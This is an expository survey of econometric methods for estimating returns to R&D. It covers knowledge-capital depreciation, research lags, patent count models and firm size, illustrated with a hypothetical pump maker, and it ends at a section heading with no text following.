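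Most researchers use a depreciation rate of 15% because Griliches settled on it in his early work and later experiments with other rates barely changed the elasticities. That makes 15% reasonable for estimating an elasticity, but it isn't evidence that 15% is the true rate, and most of the market-value and profit-model estimates are higher. A study that reports a rate of return from a stock built at 15% should therefore also report the return at, say, 10% and 30%. For the pump maker, the net return would range from 14% to 26%.

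### Private obsolescence and social knowledge

Griliches (1998) objected to the whole analogy with machines in a later chapter of *R&D and Productivity*, writing that "knowledge is not like refrigerators". Refrigerators wear out with use and age, whereas a firm's research loses value mostly because other firms invent something better or learn to copy it. δ therefore depends on how active the firm's rivals are and is unlikely to be constant.

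In this way the firm loses mainly rent, the extra profit from knowing something that others don't. Griliches gives the example of a drug company that keeps its price up when competing drugs appear and gradually loses sales. Its revenue falls, so an economist who measures output by revenue sees research capital depreciating and productivity declining. Yet the whole industry still produces about the same quantity of medicine with about the same resources. The knowledge still exists and more firms can use it, so its use across society has gone up.

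Measured depreciation also depends on the type of market. Computer makers have little power to keep prices up, so a new chip lowers the prices and revenues of older machines, but not necessarily the number sold. If the price index correctly adjusts for quality, real output falls little and the economist finds little depreciation. Firm data usually mix the two cases, since most "output" figures are sales revenue divided by an industry-wide price index.

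Social knowledge does become obsolete, though for different reasons. Knowing how to make better carbon paper is worth much less now that few people use it, and shipbuilding skills disappear when the people who have them retire. Griliches's argument implies that this loss is usually slower than the private one. Statisticians have to decide how to treat this difference when they add research to national accounts. In *Returns to R&D and the depreciation problem*, a presentation for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, Hall asked whether the economy-wide depreciation rate should be below the private rate, since part of the private loss comes from information leaking to competitors.

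Research should show a higher return in industry data than in firm data, because an industry's output includes the benefits that firms get from one another's research. Griliches saw no such pattern in most of the results. He suggested that rents depreciate faster than social knowledge, which might be part of the reason. Firms would then need a high gross return just to cover obsolescence, and this could hide a difference in net returns.

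A separate objection is that the perpetual inventory formula is linear. A dollar of research adds a dollar to the stock whether the firm already knows a great deal or almost nothing, and the thousandth engineer hired in a year adds as much as the first. Hall and Fumio Hayashi, and later Tor Jakob Klette, proposed a multiplicative version:

K(t) = K(t−1)^s × R(t)^(1−s)

Here s is between 0 and 1, and a higher s gives old knowledge more weight. If s is 0.8, doubling this year's research raises the stock by 2^0.2, or about 15%, in every firm. The firm with the larger stock gains more in absolute terms, as it should if engineers build on earlier discoveries. Under the linear formula with 15% depreciation, doubling research would raise the pump maker's year-end stock by 19%, from 525 to 625. For a newcomer that also spends 100 but starts with a stock of 100, the increase would be 54%.

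The multiplicative version has the awkward property that a single year without research reduces the stock to zero. It is also harder to estimate. Since nobody observes K, economists eliminate it from the equations and relate productivity growth to research and to past output or productivity, so temporary shocks to output affect both sides of the regression. Griliches found the results from such models interesting but not fully convincing, and the linear formula has remained standard.

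### How long research takes to affect productivity

The perpetual inventory method also assumes that research spending has its full effect on the stock in the year it occurs, and that the effect declines from then on. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis accepts this assumption on the grounds that research adds to a firm's knowledge immediately. But new knowledge can't raise output until the firm has a product to sell or a process to run.

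For companies, the delay seems to be a few years. In a 2010 US government survey of 6,381 firms, research took an average of 1.94 years to begin contributing to profit, and about four years in pharmaceuticals. David Ravenscraft and F. M. Scherer found that 45% of companies reported one to two years between starting development and introducing the product, and 40% reported two to five. Their regressions suggested that the effect on profits rises and then falls, with an average lag of four to six years. Basic research takes much longer, and James Adams found that the best-fitting lags for the effects of academic science on industry were between 10 and 30 years.

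Estimates of whole lag patterns, like estimates of depreciation, are unreliable because spending changes too little from year to year. Alston, Pardey and Ruttan (2008) recall in *Research Lags Revisited* that Griliches advised economists in 1979 to assume a plausible shape instead of expecting to find one in the data. The choice of shape hardly affects comparisons across firms, because a firm that spends heavily this year probably also spent heavily five years ago.

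Agricultural economists have much longer records and use much longer lags. In *R&D lags in economic models*, Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025) fitted the main competing models to long-run data for American agriculture. They rejected the models that are standard in studies of industrial research and economic growth, on both theoretical and statistical grounds. Their preferred model spreads the effect of research over 50 years following a gamma distribution, a curve that can rise slowly to a peak and then tail off. With this model, they estimated that a 1% larger knowledge stock raises farm TFP by 0.21%, and that an additional dollar of research brings $18 of benefits. The elasticity was 0.28 in their 2023 working paper, so even with 50-year lags the estimate depends somewhat on how the analysis is done.

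Lags have a large effect on rates of return. Research that costs $100 and yields a single benefit of $300 earns about 44% a year if the benefit comes after three years, and under 6% if it comes after twenty. If a model's lags are too short, benefits from old research look like quick returns on recent research.

Alston, Pardey and colleagues argue in *Slow Magic* (2023) that industrial studies make this mistake too, because they leave out many of the years it takes to develop a technology and get people to adopt it. The argument is strongest for social returns. Hybrid corn took over a decade to spread from Iowa to Alabama, and farmers kept benefiting long after that. The firm that pays for an invention may earn most of its profit before rivals catch up, so a short lag that is right for the private return can be much too short for the social one.

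### The price of research

The R in the formula should measure the quantity of research, so economists have to remove price changes from the spending figures. If the pump maker's budget rises by 10% and its engineers and materials cost 6% more, the company is doing only about 4% more research. The ideal price index would track the cost of each component of R&D. A common substitute, which Griliches developed with Adam Jaffe, combines an index of hourly pay with a general price index for corporate output.

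The choice of price index makes little difference in most firm-level studies. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compared the Jaffe-Griliches index with the price index for the whole economy and got similar results, and Dietmar Harhoff found the same for Germany with investment price indices. This is expected in a regression with year effects, because a national index changes every firm's deflated research spending by the same percentage in a given year, and the year effects absorb most of that change.

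Prices matter much more when estimating how much research a government gets for its money. The number of trained scientists can't grow quickly, so higher public spending partly raises their pay. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that federal research spending raised the pay of American scientists significantly, especially of physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is related to defense. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50% too high. For example, if a 10% larger budget buys only 7% more research because costs rise, an economist who counts the full 10% overstates the added research by 43%. Companies that receive no federal money also have to pay the higher salaries, so public research can displace some of theirs.

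Even an accurate index of pay and materials would miss changes in how much research the same inputs produce. Suppose a computer simulation lets the pump maker's engineers test in a day what used to take them a month. The cost of getting a given result has fallen sharply, but the engineers' salaries haven't, so the index doesn't fall. Griliches warned that no available price series captures such changes. In the regressions, these changes count as higher research productivity, although they could equally be described as a fall in the price of research.

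## Estimating how patents respond to research spending

A company's yearly patent count is a whole number, and for many companies it is often zero. Zero has no logarithm, so a regression on logarithms can't use those years without some adjustment. Pakes and Griliches added a dummy variable for years without patents, which amounts to estimating what number should replace zero. Their estimates were between 0.1 and 0.7 patents. Only 3% of the observations on their 121 large firms were zeros, so the adjustment made little difference, but samples with many small firms have far more zeros.

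A common shortcut is to add one to every patent count before taking logarithms, but this distorts the estimated elasticity for firms with few patents. Suppose a small pump maker doubles its research spending and goes from one patent a year to two, so its true elasticity is 1. Adding one changes the counts to two and three, and the elasticity appears to be 0.58. For a company that doubles its spending and goes from 100 patents to 200, the same calculation gives 0.99.

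### Poisson and negative binomial models

Count models avoid the problem by relating research to the expected number of patents, which can be a fraction and is never exactly zero. The simplest one uses the Poisson distribution:

expected patents λ = exp(β × log R + controls)

probability of n patents = e^(−λ) × λ^n / n!

R is research spending, and the controls are variables such as industry and year. Since exp(β × log R) equals R^β, β is the elasticity of expected patents with respect to research spending. In the model, a firm with an expected count of two patents a year has a 14% chance of getting none, and a firm with an expected count of half a patent has a 61% chance. The model therefore accounts for zeros without a special rule.

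The Poisson distribution also requires the variance of the count to equal its mean. A firm with a mean of 100 patents would have a standard deviation of 10, so it would nearly always get between 80 and 120. Real patent counts vary more than that. The extra variation doesn't bias β if the equation for λ is right, but it makes the usual standard errors too small. If the variance is four times the mean, the usual standard errors are half as large as they should be.

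The negative binomial model allows for this variation by multiplying λ by a random factor that averages 1. In its most common version:

variance = λ + αλ²

Here α is the variance of the random factor. If α is 0.25, the standard deviation of the patent count is about 51 for the firm that expects 100 patents.

The two models also weight firms differently. Poisson estimation measures errors in number of patents, so an error of 60 patents at I.B.M. has roughly the same influence as errors of one patent at each of 60 toolmakers. Negative binomial estimation divides each error by 1 + αλ, which greatly reduces the influence of large firms. If the same elasticity applied to every firm, the choice of model would matter little in a large sample.

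The choice of estimation method mattered a good deal when Bound, Cummins and colleagues (1984) compared American manufacturers in 1976. As Griliches recounts, the elasticity was below 1 in the Poisson model and in nonlinear least squares, which fits the same curve by minimizing squared errors in the patent count. It was above 1 in the negative binomial model and in an ordinary logarithmic regression. Bound and colleagues preferred the negative binomial, but describing the variance better doesn't correct a wrong equation for the mean. The differing estimates suggest that no single elasticity fits both the small and the large firms in their sample.

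### Removing permanent differences between firms

Hausman, Hall and Griliches (1984), in *Econometric Models for Count Data with an Application to the Patents-R&D Relationship*, extended both models to panels, which follow the same firms for several years. Their fixed-effects Poisson model gives each firm its own multiplier, a:

expected patents in year t = a × exp(β × log R(t) + controls)

They don't need to estimate a for each firm. Instead, they take the firm's total patents over the whole period as given and model how that total divides among the years. Without controls, the formula is:

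expected share of year t = R(t)^β / (sum of R^β over all years)

Suppose the pump maker spends $1 million, $2 million and $4 million in three successive years and gets 30 patents in all. If β is 0.5, the expected division is 6.8, 9.6 and 13.6 patents. A rival whose lawyers file ten times as many patents for the same research has the same expected shares, because the multiplier cancels out. The best estimate of β is the value that makes the actual divisions at all the firms most likely. A firm without a patent in any year drops out because it has no patents to divide between years.

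The original derivation assumed that each count followed a Poisson distribution and that a firm's good and bad years were independent. Jeffrey Wooldridge proved in 1999 that neither assumption is necessary (Brown and Wooldridge, 2023, *More Efficient Estimation of Multiplicative Panel Data Models*). If the equation for expected patents is right, the estimate approaches the true β as the number of firms grows, whatever the variance of the counts and however long a run of good or bad years lasts. The outcome doesn't have to be a whole number, so economists can use the same estimator for citation-weighted patents. They need standard errors that allow for the extra variation and for the dependence between a firm's years.

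The fixed-effects negative binomial model is less robust than fixed-effects Poisson. In Hausman and colleagues' version, a firm's constant determines both the mean of its patent count and the ratio of the variance to the mean. If firms don't follow that pattern, the estimate of β can be biased. Fixed-effects Poisson is therefore usually the better choice for estimating the effect of research. The negative binomial is more useful for predicting the whole distribution of counts, including the chance that a firm will get no patents next year.

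A third option, random effects, treats the firm constants as random draws unrelated to research spending. This makes the estimates more precise because it also uses differences between firms, but it biases them if better laboratories get bigger budgets. Pakes and Griliches tested the assumption on their firms and rejected it. In a similar sample of 128 firms from 1968 to 1974, Hausman and colleagues found that research-intensive firms tended to patent more than expected. Most of that correlation disappeared once they controlled for each firm's book value and whether it belonged to a science-based industry. The fixed effects in these data therefore seem to remove differences in size and industry more than differences in the talent of particular laboratories.

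### The gap between firms and within them

R&D explains about 90% of the variance in patents across firms only when firms are compared with others in their industry. Pakes and Griliches calculated the share of variance explained separately for seven industry groups, and the medians were 0.87 across firms and 0.28 within firms over time. When they pooled all 121 firms, the share across firms fell to 0.69, because industries differ in how readily they patent. The share within firms ranged from 0.11 in machinery to 0.52 in office and computing equipment, and part of it came from common time trends. Removing those trends lowered the machinery figure to 0.06.

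Griliches puts the within-firm elasticity of patents with respect to research spending at between 0.3 and 0.6 in the NBER panels, whichever estimator and weights the economist uses. Comparisons between the larger firms give about 0.8 to 1.0. The within-firm estimates imply that a company that doubles its research spending gets 23 to 52% more patents, and the comparisons between firms imply that a company that spends twice as much as another has 74 to 100% more.

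Talent and other lasting advantages probably explain part of the gap, because they inflate the cross-section estimate. But the within-firm estimate may also be too low. In the data that Pakes and Griliches used, only 4% of the variance in log R&D came from changes within firms, so fixed effects discard nearly all the differences in spending. Griliches suspected that many of the remaining changes were fluctuations in the cost of developing existing projects, which have little to do with patentable invention. These fluctuations act like measurement error and pull the coefficient toward zero. The within-firm results are therefore weak evidence that research has diminishing returns, and Griliches considered the question open.

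The early panels also showed patents falling relative to R&D. Pakes and Griliches estimated that, outside the drug industry, the number of patents from a given amount of research fell by 3 to 5% a year. Hausman and colleagues found that recent research was yielding fewer patents than earlier research had. Either research had become less productive or firms were patenting a smaller share of their discoveries, and patent counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

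### The search for a lag

The Pakes and Griliches regression includes R&D from the current year and the five years before. Brown and Wooldridge included two earlier years of R&D for 848 American firms, using patents from 1998 to 2003. The table gives the estimated elasticities, with standard errors in parentheses. The last column combines the fixed-effects Poisson conditions with others that use the correlation between a firm's good and bad years.

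| Year of the R&D | Pakes and Griliches, log regression | Brown and Wooldridge, fixed-effects Poisson | Brown and Wooldridge, combined estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same year | 0.56 (0.07) | 0.16 (0.05) | 0.18 (0.04) |
| 1 year before | −0.10 (0.09) | 0.06 (0.04) | 0.07 (0.03) |
| 2 years before | 0.05 (0.09) | 0.00 (0.07) | 0.00 (0.04) |
| 3 years before | −0.04 (0.09) | | |
| 4 years before | −0.05 (0.10) | | |
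| 5 years before | 0.19 (0.08) | | |
| Total | 0.61 (0.08) | 0.22 (0.10) | 0.25 (0.07) |

Taken literally, the first column means that research produces patents at once, has no effect for the next four years, and then produces more. Pakes and Griliches found this hard to believe. They suggested that the coefficient on the fifth year might reflect the small effects of all the research done before that year.

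As with depreciation, steady research budgets make the individual lags hard to estimate. Suppose a firm expects 70 patents, about the sample average, and its research spending has just grown by 3%. One economist believes this year's spending has an elasticity of 0.5 and last year's 0.1, and another believes the reverse. Their predictions differ by about 1.2%, or less than one patent, while chance alone moves the count by at least eight. The total elasticity, which both economists put at 0.6, is much easier to estimate.

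Bronwyn Hall, Griliches and Jerry Hausman studied the question again in 1986, using data on 346 American manufacturers from 1970 to 1979. According to Griliches, the relationship between patents and R&D spending was again almost contemporaneous, and the effects of earlier years' spending were small and poorly estimated. José Montalvo reanalyzed these data in 1997 with a method that allows past patents to influence later R&D, and found a significant effect from the previous year's spending but not from the current year's. In *Patents, R&D and lag effects* (2008), Gurmu and Pérez-Sebastián used data from 1982 to 1992. They attributed over 60% of the total elasticity to the current year's spending and found larger lag effects than earlier studies found for the 1970s.

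A strong link between research spending and patents in the same year doesn't prove that research produces results that fast. Firms file early in a project, and data on individual projects show that they take only about 1.3 years on average from start to completion. Causation may also run the other way, since a promising discovery can lead a firm to file a patent and then spend heavily on development. Griliches drew a similar conclusion from Ariel Pakes's study of share prices. An event that makes a research program more valuable seems to raise spending on it for years afterward, and the firm patents the results almost as soon as it has them.

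### Models with feedback

Fixed-effects Poisson assumes that the unexplained part of this year's patents is unrelated to R&D in every year, including later ones. This assumption fails if patents influence later research budgets, as when a pump maker expands its laboratory after a lucky year. It also fails if the model includes last year's patents as an explanatory variable, as it might if inventions build on one another.

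Putting last year's count inside the exponential is a poor way to model such building. With a coefficient of 0.02, a firm that got 100 patents last year would expect over seven times as many this year as an otherwise identical firm that got none. Blundell, Griffith and Windmeijer (2002), in *Individual effects and dynamics in count data models*, proposed a linear feedback model instead:

expected patents = φ × last year's patents + a × exp(β × log R + controls)

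If φ is 0.5, each patent last year adds 0.5 to the expected number of patents this year. If a firm's research spending stays constant, its expected patents settle at the second term divided by 1 − φ, so β is the long-run elasticity of patents with respect to research spending. If φ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, a permanent 10% increase in research spending raises patents by about 3% in the first year and eventually by about 6%.

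Economists estimate such models by comparing adjacent years. If we ignore φ and the pump maker's growth in R&D implies 10% more patents this year than last, then dividing this year's count by 1.1 and subtracting last year's should give zero on average, whatever the firm's multiplier is. Economists look for the β at which these differences are unrelated to R&D in earlier years. This is an application of the generalized method of moments (GMM), which chooses coefficients so that the data come as close as possible to satisfying conditions that should hold on average.

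GMM allows for lucky years but needs earlier R&D to predict later changes in R&D. Research budgets are persistent, so this prediction is weak and the estimates can be badly biased. Windmeijer (2006), in *GMM for panel count data models*, warned that the usual significance tests are also unreliable in small samples. Jochmans (2021), in *Bias in Instrumental-Variable Estimators of Fixed-Effect Models for Count Data*, showed that two standard instrumental-variable estimators for count models generally don't reach the true value when firm constants are added in short panels, however many firms the panels include.

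Another solution uses the fact that patent records often go back further than R&D records. Blundell, Griffith and van Reenen (1995), in *Dynamic Count Data Models of Technological Innovation*, used each firm's innovations from before the sample began to control for permanent differences between firms. Blundell, Griffith and Windmeijer developed a related estimator, which performed well on small simulated samples. The approach depends on a firm's early record reflecting its later ability, so a company that built its first serious laboratory just before the sample began would look less inventive than it is.

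### Estimates from later data

Brown and Wooldridge estimated total elasticities of 0.22 and 0.25, well below the 0.61 from the early 1970s. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% interval is about 0.12 to 0.38 for the 0.25 estimate and about 0.45 to 0.77 for the 0.61 estimate. But the drop is not good evidence that research had become less effective, because the later study covers seven times as many firms and includes only two earlier years of R&D, and companies had changed their reasons for patenting in the meantime.

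Firm constants remain hard to combine with feedback, even in larger datasets. Blazsek and Escribano (2015), in *Dynamic Conditional Score Patent Count Panel Data Models*, studied 488,149 patents held by 4,476 American firms from 1979 to 2000. Their best-fitting model adjusts a firm's expected patent count according to the percentage by which its earlier counts were above or below expectation. They left out firm constants because the likelihood has no closed form when they are included. This is reasonable for a forecast, but the R&D coefficients then also reflect lasting differences between firms.

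### Reading a reported patent elasticity

A patent elasticity is hard to interpret without answers to these questions:

- Does the estimate compare firms or follow them over time? If it uses firm constants, the study should report how much R&D changed within firms and how many firms dropped out because they never patented.
- How did the economist treat the zeros? If the study dropped them or added one to each count, the estimate should be checked against a Poisson model.
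- Which patents and which firms carry the most weight? A citation-weighted count can depend on a few patents, and a Poisson estimate on a few giant companies. Leaving out the ten largest firms is a simple test.
- Is the number a first-year effect or a total over several years? In the fixed-effects Poisson column above, the first is 0.16 and the second 0.22.
- Is the input this year's spending or accumulated research capital? French data in *Estimating the innovation function from patent numbers* relate European patent applications to research capital. If the pump maker with a stock of $525 million raises its yearly spending from $100 million to $110 million, the stock grows by only about 2% more in the first year. An elasticity of 0.5 with respect to the stock then means about 1% more patents that year, compared with about 5% if the same elasticity applied to spending.

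## Firm size and returns to scale in research

If research has constant returns to scale, a company that doubles its research spending gets twice as many inventions, so the elasticity of inventions with respect to spending is 1. The elasticity is below 1 under diminishing returns and above 1 under increasing returns. The effects of a merger, for example, depend on which applies, since two pump makers of equal size that combine their laboratories should get more inventions than before if returns are increasing, and fewer if they are diminishing.

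An estimate below 1 can have causes other than diminishing returns to research. Large companies may patent a smaller share of what they discover, small ones may leave part of their research spending out of their accounts, or the small companies in the data may be unusually inventive.

### Four answers from the same firms

Bound, Cummins and colleagues (1984), in *Who Does R&D and Who Patents?*, used 2,582 American manufacturers of all sizes, 1,479 of which reported R&D for 1976. They let the elasticity change with the size of the research budget by adding the square of log R&D to the equation, and they fitted it in four ways. Their coefficients give these elasticities:

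| Method | R&D of $1 million | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic regression | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.14 | 1.53 |
| Negative binomial | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Poisson | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Nonlinear least squares | 2.18 | 1.44 | 0.71 | −0.03 |

Griliches interpreted the first two methods as showing increasing returns and the other two as showing diminishing returns. This interpretation describes how the elasticity changes with the budget better than it describes the elasticity's level, since the negative binomial elasticity never reaches 1. Over half of the firms had no patents that year, so the results depend heavily on how much weight each method gives to small firms. Taken literally, the last figure in the table means that the largest companies get nothing from additional research.

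Griliches splits the sample at $2 million of R&D and reports that the elasticity of patents with respect to R&D averages 0.44 for the 1,015 firms below that level and 1.04 for the 483 above it. The estimate for the higher-spending group falls to 0.8, with a standard error of 0.1, when the regression includes a separate constant for firms without patents.

Even an elasticity of 0.8 is compatible with constant returns if R&D is a noisy measure of the research that leads to patents, because noise in the input pulls the estimate toward zero. Griliches therefore regressed R&D on patents and found that firms with 1% more patents had 0.76% more R&D. The reciprocal, 1.3, is too high if patents are noisy as well, so the true elasticity should lie between 0.8 and 1.3, provided the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values. Applying the same method to changes within firms gives a lower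 bound of about 0.3–0.6 and an upper bound of about 5–10, a range too wide to be useful.

Bound and colleagues tentatively concluded that returns are nearly constant above $2 million and start to diminish somewhere above $100 million. That seems to overstate returns toward the top of the range. When they fitted the four methods to only the firms above $2 million, all four gave an elasticity between 0.59 and 0.72 at $100 million, whereas constant returns would give an elasticity of 1.

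### Why small firms look so productive

The typical firm with both R&D and patents got about two patents per $1 million of research. The range ran from one-seventh of a patent to ninety, and the high ratios were mostly in small firms. But few small firms were in the data at all, as Griliches showed by comparing the sample with the census:

| Employees | Firms in the sample | Firms in the census | Share in the sample |
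|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 24 | 16,000 | 0.15% |
| 10–99 | 301 | 14,300 | 2.1% |
| 100–999 | 952 | 9,000 | 10.6% |
| 1,000 or more | 1,267 | 1,900 | 67% |

Almost every large manufacturer is publicly traded, while a company with eight employees needs to attract investors before it can go public, and a promising patent is a good way to attract them.

Suppose that returns are constant and every firm expects two patents per $1 million of research spending. A firm that spends $100,000 a year expects 0.2 patents a year, and under a Poisson distribution about 82% of such firms get none. If only firms with at least one patent attract investors and enter the data, the small firms in the data average 1.1 patents, or 11 per $1 million. Firms that spend $10 million expect 20 patents, and nearly all of them are in the data. An economist who compares the two groups will estimate an elasticity of 0.63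 when the true value is 1. Actual selection is less strict, but nobody can correct for it without data on the missing firms.

Small firms also do more of their research outside formal R&D. In Italian data that Griliches cites, formal R&D produced 39% of the patents in firms with fewer than 100 employees and 63% in firms with more than 1,000. If informal research is equally productive, this difference alone makes the small firms look about 1.6 times as productive per reported dollar as the large ones. Using a single year's budget adds to the problem, because this year's patents may come from last year's research. In the 1982 version of their paper, Bound and colleagues expected this error to be far worse for small firms and called their finding about those firms "highly tentative".

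Griliches also suggested that small firms patent more eagerly, since a new company's survival may depend on its patents. Later evidence gives this less support. Clancy and Dyèvre, in *The Size of Firms and the Nature of Innovation*, describe a survey of more than 40,000 American firms that Filippo Mezzanotti and Timothy Simcoe analyzed in 2022. Of the firms with over $1 billion in sales, 69% rated patents as somewhat or very important, compared with 24% of those with under $10 million. But Griliches was writing about successful newcomers, which may well care more about patents than the average small firm in the survey.

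Some studies measure research output without using patents. Clancy and Dyèvre report that David Argente and coauthors counted new consumer products in store scanner data from 2006 to 2015. Relative to the number of products they already sold, the largest firms introduced about half as many new products as the smallest, and over 80% fewer after an adjustment for quality. Patenting habits can't easily explain this result, so part of the small-firm advantage in consumer goods is probably real. Drug development seems to be an exception. *R&D Costs, Innovative Output and Firm Size in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1995) found that among 12 American-owned companies, larger firms had lower research costs per approved drug.

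### Schumpeter's case for large firms

Joseph Schumpeter, and later John Kenneth Galbraith, argued that large firms produce more than their share of technological advances. Cohen, Levin and Mowery (1987), in *Firm Size and R&D Intensity*, list the usual reasons. Large firms can pay for risky projects out of their own profits, and a large laboratory may be more efficient than a small one. A company with high sales can spread the fixed cost of an invention over more units. Large firms may also have better marketing and financial planning to support their research.

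Cohen and colleagues tested whether size raises R&D intensity, which is research spending as a share of sales. They used government data that reported R&D separately for each line of business, covering 2,494 business units of 345 American companies. This let them distinguish the size of a business unit from the size of the company that owned it. At first, units of larger companies seemed slightly more research-intensive, but a company's sales had to be $17 billion higher for intensity to rise by one percentage point.

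Even this small effect depended on seven of the 1,797 units that did research. They belonged to some of the largest manufacturers and had unusually high recorded R&D, apparently because of military work, how companies divided research costs between related products, or how the data defined industries. Without them, the effect fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant after controls for industry. Size explained less than 1% of the variance in R&D intensity, while industry explained nearly half. Larger business units were more likely to do some research, but among units that did research, size made no difference to intensity.

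Nearly all of these companies were among the thousand largest in the country, so the result provides little evidence about small firms. It also concerns research spending, not research output. If research spending is proportional to sales while patents per research dollar decline with firm size, large companies appear to be wasting money, and it is odd that they haven't cut back.

### Cost spreading

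*A Reprise of Size and R&D* (Cohen and Klepper, 1996) explains this pattern with a model in which size is an advantage. A firm that makes more pumps gains more from an invention that makes each pump cheaper to produce, so it can profit from research projects that a smaller firm would reject.

Two hypothetical pump makers have equally good engineers and the same list of possible projects. Each project saves $12 per pump for one year. The cheapest costs $125,000, and each one after that costs twice as much as the last.

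| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps sold per year | 100,000 | 800,000 |
| Value of one invention | $1.2 million | $9.6 million |
| Most expensive project worth doing | $1 million | $8 million |
| Inventions | 4 | 7 |
| Research spending | $1.9 million | $15.9 million |
| Inventions per $1 million of research | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Savings per dollar of research | $2.56 | $4.23 |

The large firm sells eight times as many pumps and spends about eight times as much on research, which is consistent with the data. It gets only a fifth as many inventions per dollar, and comparing the two firms would give an estimated elasticity of 0.26. Yet it earns more on its research, and it would lose money by stopping after four projects. The low elasticity correctly reflects the rising cost of successive projects, which any firm would face, and doesn't mean that the large firm is worse at inventing.

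Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invention Value, Inventive Capability and the Large Firm Advantage* that the model needs two assumptions. The first is that firms profit from inventions mainly by using them in their own products, because selling or licensing them is difficult. The second is that a firm's future sales depend on its current sales, so a small firm with a good invention can't quickly become a large one.

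Cohen and Klepper also assumed that large and small firms are equally good at inventing. Arora and colleagues dropped this assumption and looked for a way to test it. In their model, a firm's nth project has a quality of A − bn, the firm captures a share v of the value it creates, and total research costs are dn²/2. The most profitable number of projects is:

n = A / (b + d/v)

A firm that is better at inventing has a higher A, which raises both the average quality of its inventions and their average value to the firm. A firm that is better at making money from inventions has a higher v and goes further down its list of projects. With A at 10 and b and d at 1, raising v from 1/4 to 2/3 increases the number of projects from two to four. Average quality falls from 9 to 8, but average value to the firm rises from 2.25 to 5.33.

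Data on 2,786 listed American companies from 1980 to 2015 fit the second case. NBER's *Why Larger Firms Produce Higher Value Inventions* reports that the average value of a patent rises from under $5 million in the quarter of firms with the lowest sales to about $35 million in the quarter with the highest, while average citations per patent fall from over 1.5 to about 1.15. The link between size and quality was weaker in industries where firms often license or sell their technology, as cost spreading predicts. But the small firms in this sample are again listed companies, so their patents may be better than those of small firms in general.

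Patent counts may also miss much of what large firms invent. Cohen and Klepper argue in a companion paper, *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries* (1996), that the return on research into production processes depends especially strongly on a firm's current output, because a better process is hard to sell and brings little growth. Large firms should therefore do relatively more of this research. Clancy and Dyèvre, in *Big firms have different incentives*, cite a 1994 survey in which 35% of respondents considered patents effective for protecting new products, but only 23% considered them effective for new processes.

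### Improving old products or entering new markets

Large firms' patents may also get fewer citations because of what these firms choose to invent. In *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations*, Akcigit and Kerr (2018) matched census records to the patents of 23,927 American firms from 1982 to 1997. They distinguish internal innovation, which improves a firm's existing products, from external innovation, which takes it into new ones. Larger firms spend a smaller share of their R&D on areas where they have no sales yet, and they cite their own earlier patents more. Patents that mostly cite the firm's own work receive fewer citations from others.

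Akcigit and Kerr found that patents per employee fall steeply with size among firms that patented in every five-year period. Part of the decline is arithmetic, since a firm with three employees and at least one patent can't have less than one-third of a patent per employee. The number of employees is also a poor measure of research input. The evidence on quality avoids both problems. On average, about 10% of a firm's patents rank among the most cited tenth in their field and year, and this share is about one percentage point lower in a firm with 370 employees than in one with 17.

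Using a growth model fitted to these data, they estimate that a major innovation costs 25% more for a firm at the 90th percentile of size than for the median innovative firm. They attribute the differences in innovation to firms' investment choices rather than their research abilities. But the model gives all firms access to the same kinds of research from the start, so it shows that choices could produce the pattern but doesn't rule out that small firms are also better at finding new ideas.

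### Could a large firm escape by splitting up?

Griliches thought diminishing returns among large firms were implausible because a company that had them could split itself into divisions or separate firms.

The pump example shows the problem with this. If the large firm split into eight independent companies, each would sell 100,000 pumps and carry out the same four cheap projects. Together they would spend $15 million and might file 32 patents instead of 7, so patents per research dollar would rise almost fivefold. But the savings in production costs would fall from $84 to $48 per pump, and from $67 million to $38 million in total. A profitable firm would therefore stay whole and accept the low patent yield.

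The argument works better for a company whose divisions make unrelated products, such as pumps and toothpaste. The divisions have separate lists of research projects, so splitting the company loses little, and each division can already run its research as if it were independent. This may be why returns look roughly constant among many of the larger firms in the 1976 data.

Splitting can also break up a laboratory that benefits from its size. *Scale, Scope and Spillovers* (1996), a study of drug discovery, found that larger research efforts gained from sharing fixed costs and from using knowledge from one program in another. Arora and colleagues report that a later study of drug development at the same firms found a benefit from running more programs but none from scale itself.

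Large companies may still hold back some inventions that a spin-off would pursue. Clancy and Dyèvre describe work by Ufuk Akcigit and Nathan Goldschlag, who compared inventors hired by large, old firms with similar inventors hired by young ones. Those at the large firms later applied for 6% fewer patents and earned 13% more, so their pay per patent was about 20% higher. One possible reason is that a new product takes sales from an established firm's existing products, so its managers assign inventors to other work. A spin-off wouldn't have this worry, but it would take some of its sales from the parent company, so shareholders who owned both would gain less than the extra patents suggest.

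## Estimating how productivity responds to research capital

Patent regressions estimate how many inventions research yields, but inventions differ enormously in how much they add to output, and firms never patent many of their improvements. Economists can avoid both problems by relating research directly to output. They usually fit a Cobb–Douglas production function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results:

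output = A × labor^α × capital^β × K^γ × e^u

K is the R&D capital stock, A covers general technical progress and lasting differences between firms, and u is the error. Taking logarithms gives the usual linear regression for output. If the elasticity γ is 0.08, a firm that doubles its research capital and changes nothing else produces 2^0.08 times as much, or about 5.7% more.

Taken literally, the equation implies that a firm without research capital produces nothing, so economists usually leave out firms that report no R&D. Hall and colleagues describe French studies that instead estimated these firms' research capital and found that research earned about the same return in firms with and without reported R&D.

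The growth form of the equation compares each year with the year before, which removes a firm's permanent advantages:

output growth = year effect + α × labor growth + β × capital growth + γ × K growth + error

A further version estimates a rate of return directly. If Y is output and ρ is the gross return, γ equals ρ × K/Y, so γ times the growth rate of K equals ρ times the dollar change in K, divided by Y. That change is this year's research spending, R, minus the depreciation of the old stock. Subtracting the contributions of labor and capital from output growth leaves:

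TFP growth = year effect + ρ × (R − δK)/Y + error

Economists usually set δ to zero, so that the explanatory variable is simply R&D intensity, R/Y.

### A common elasticity or a common return

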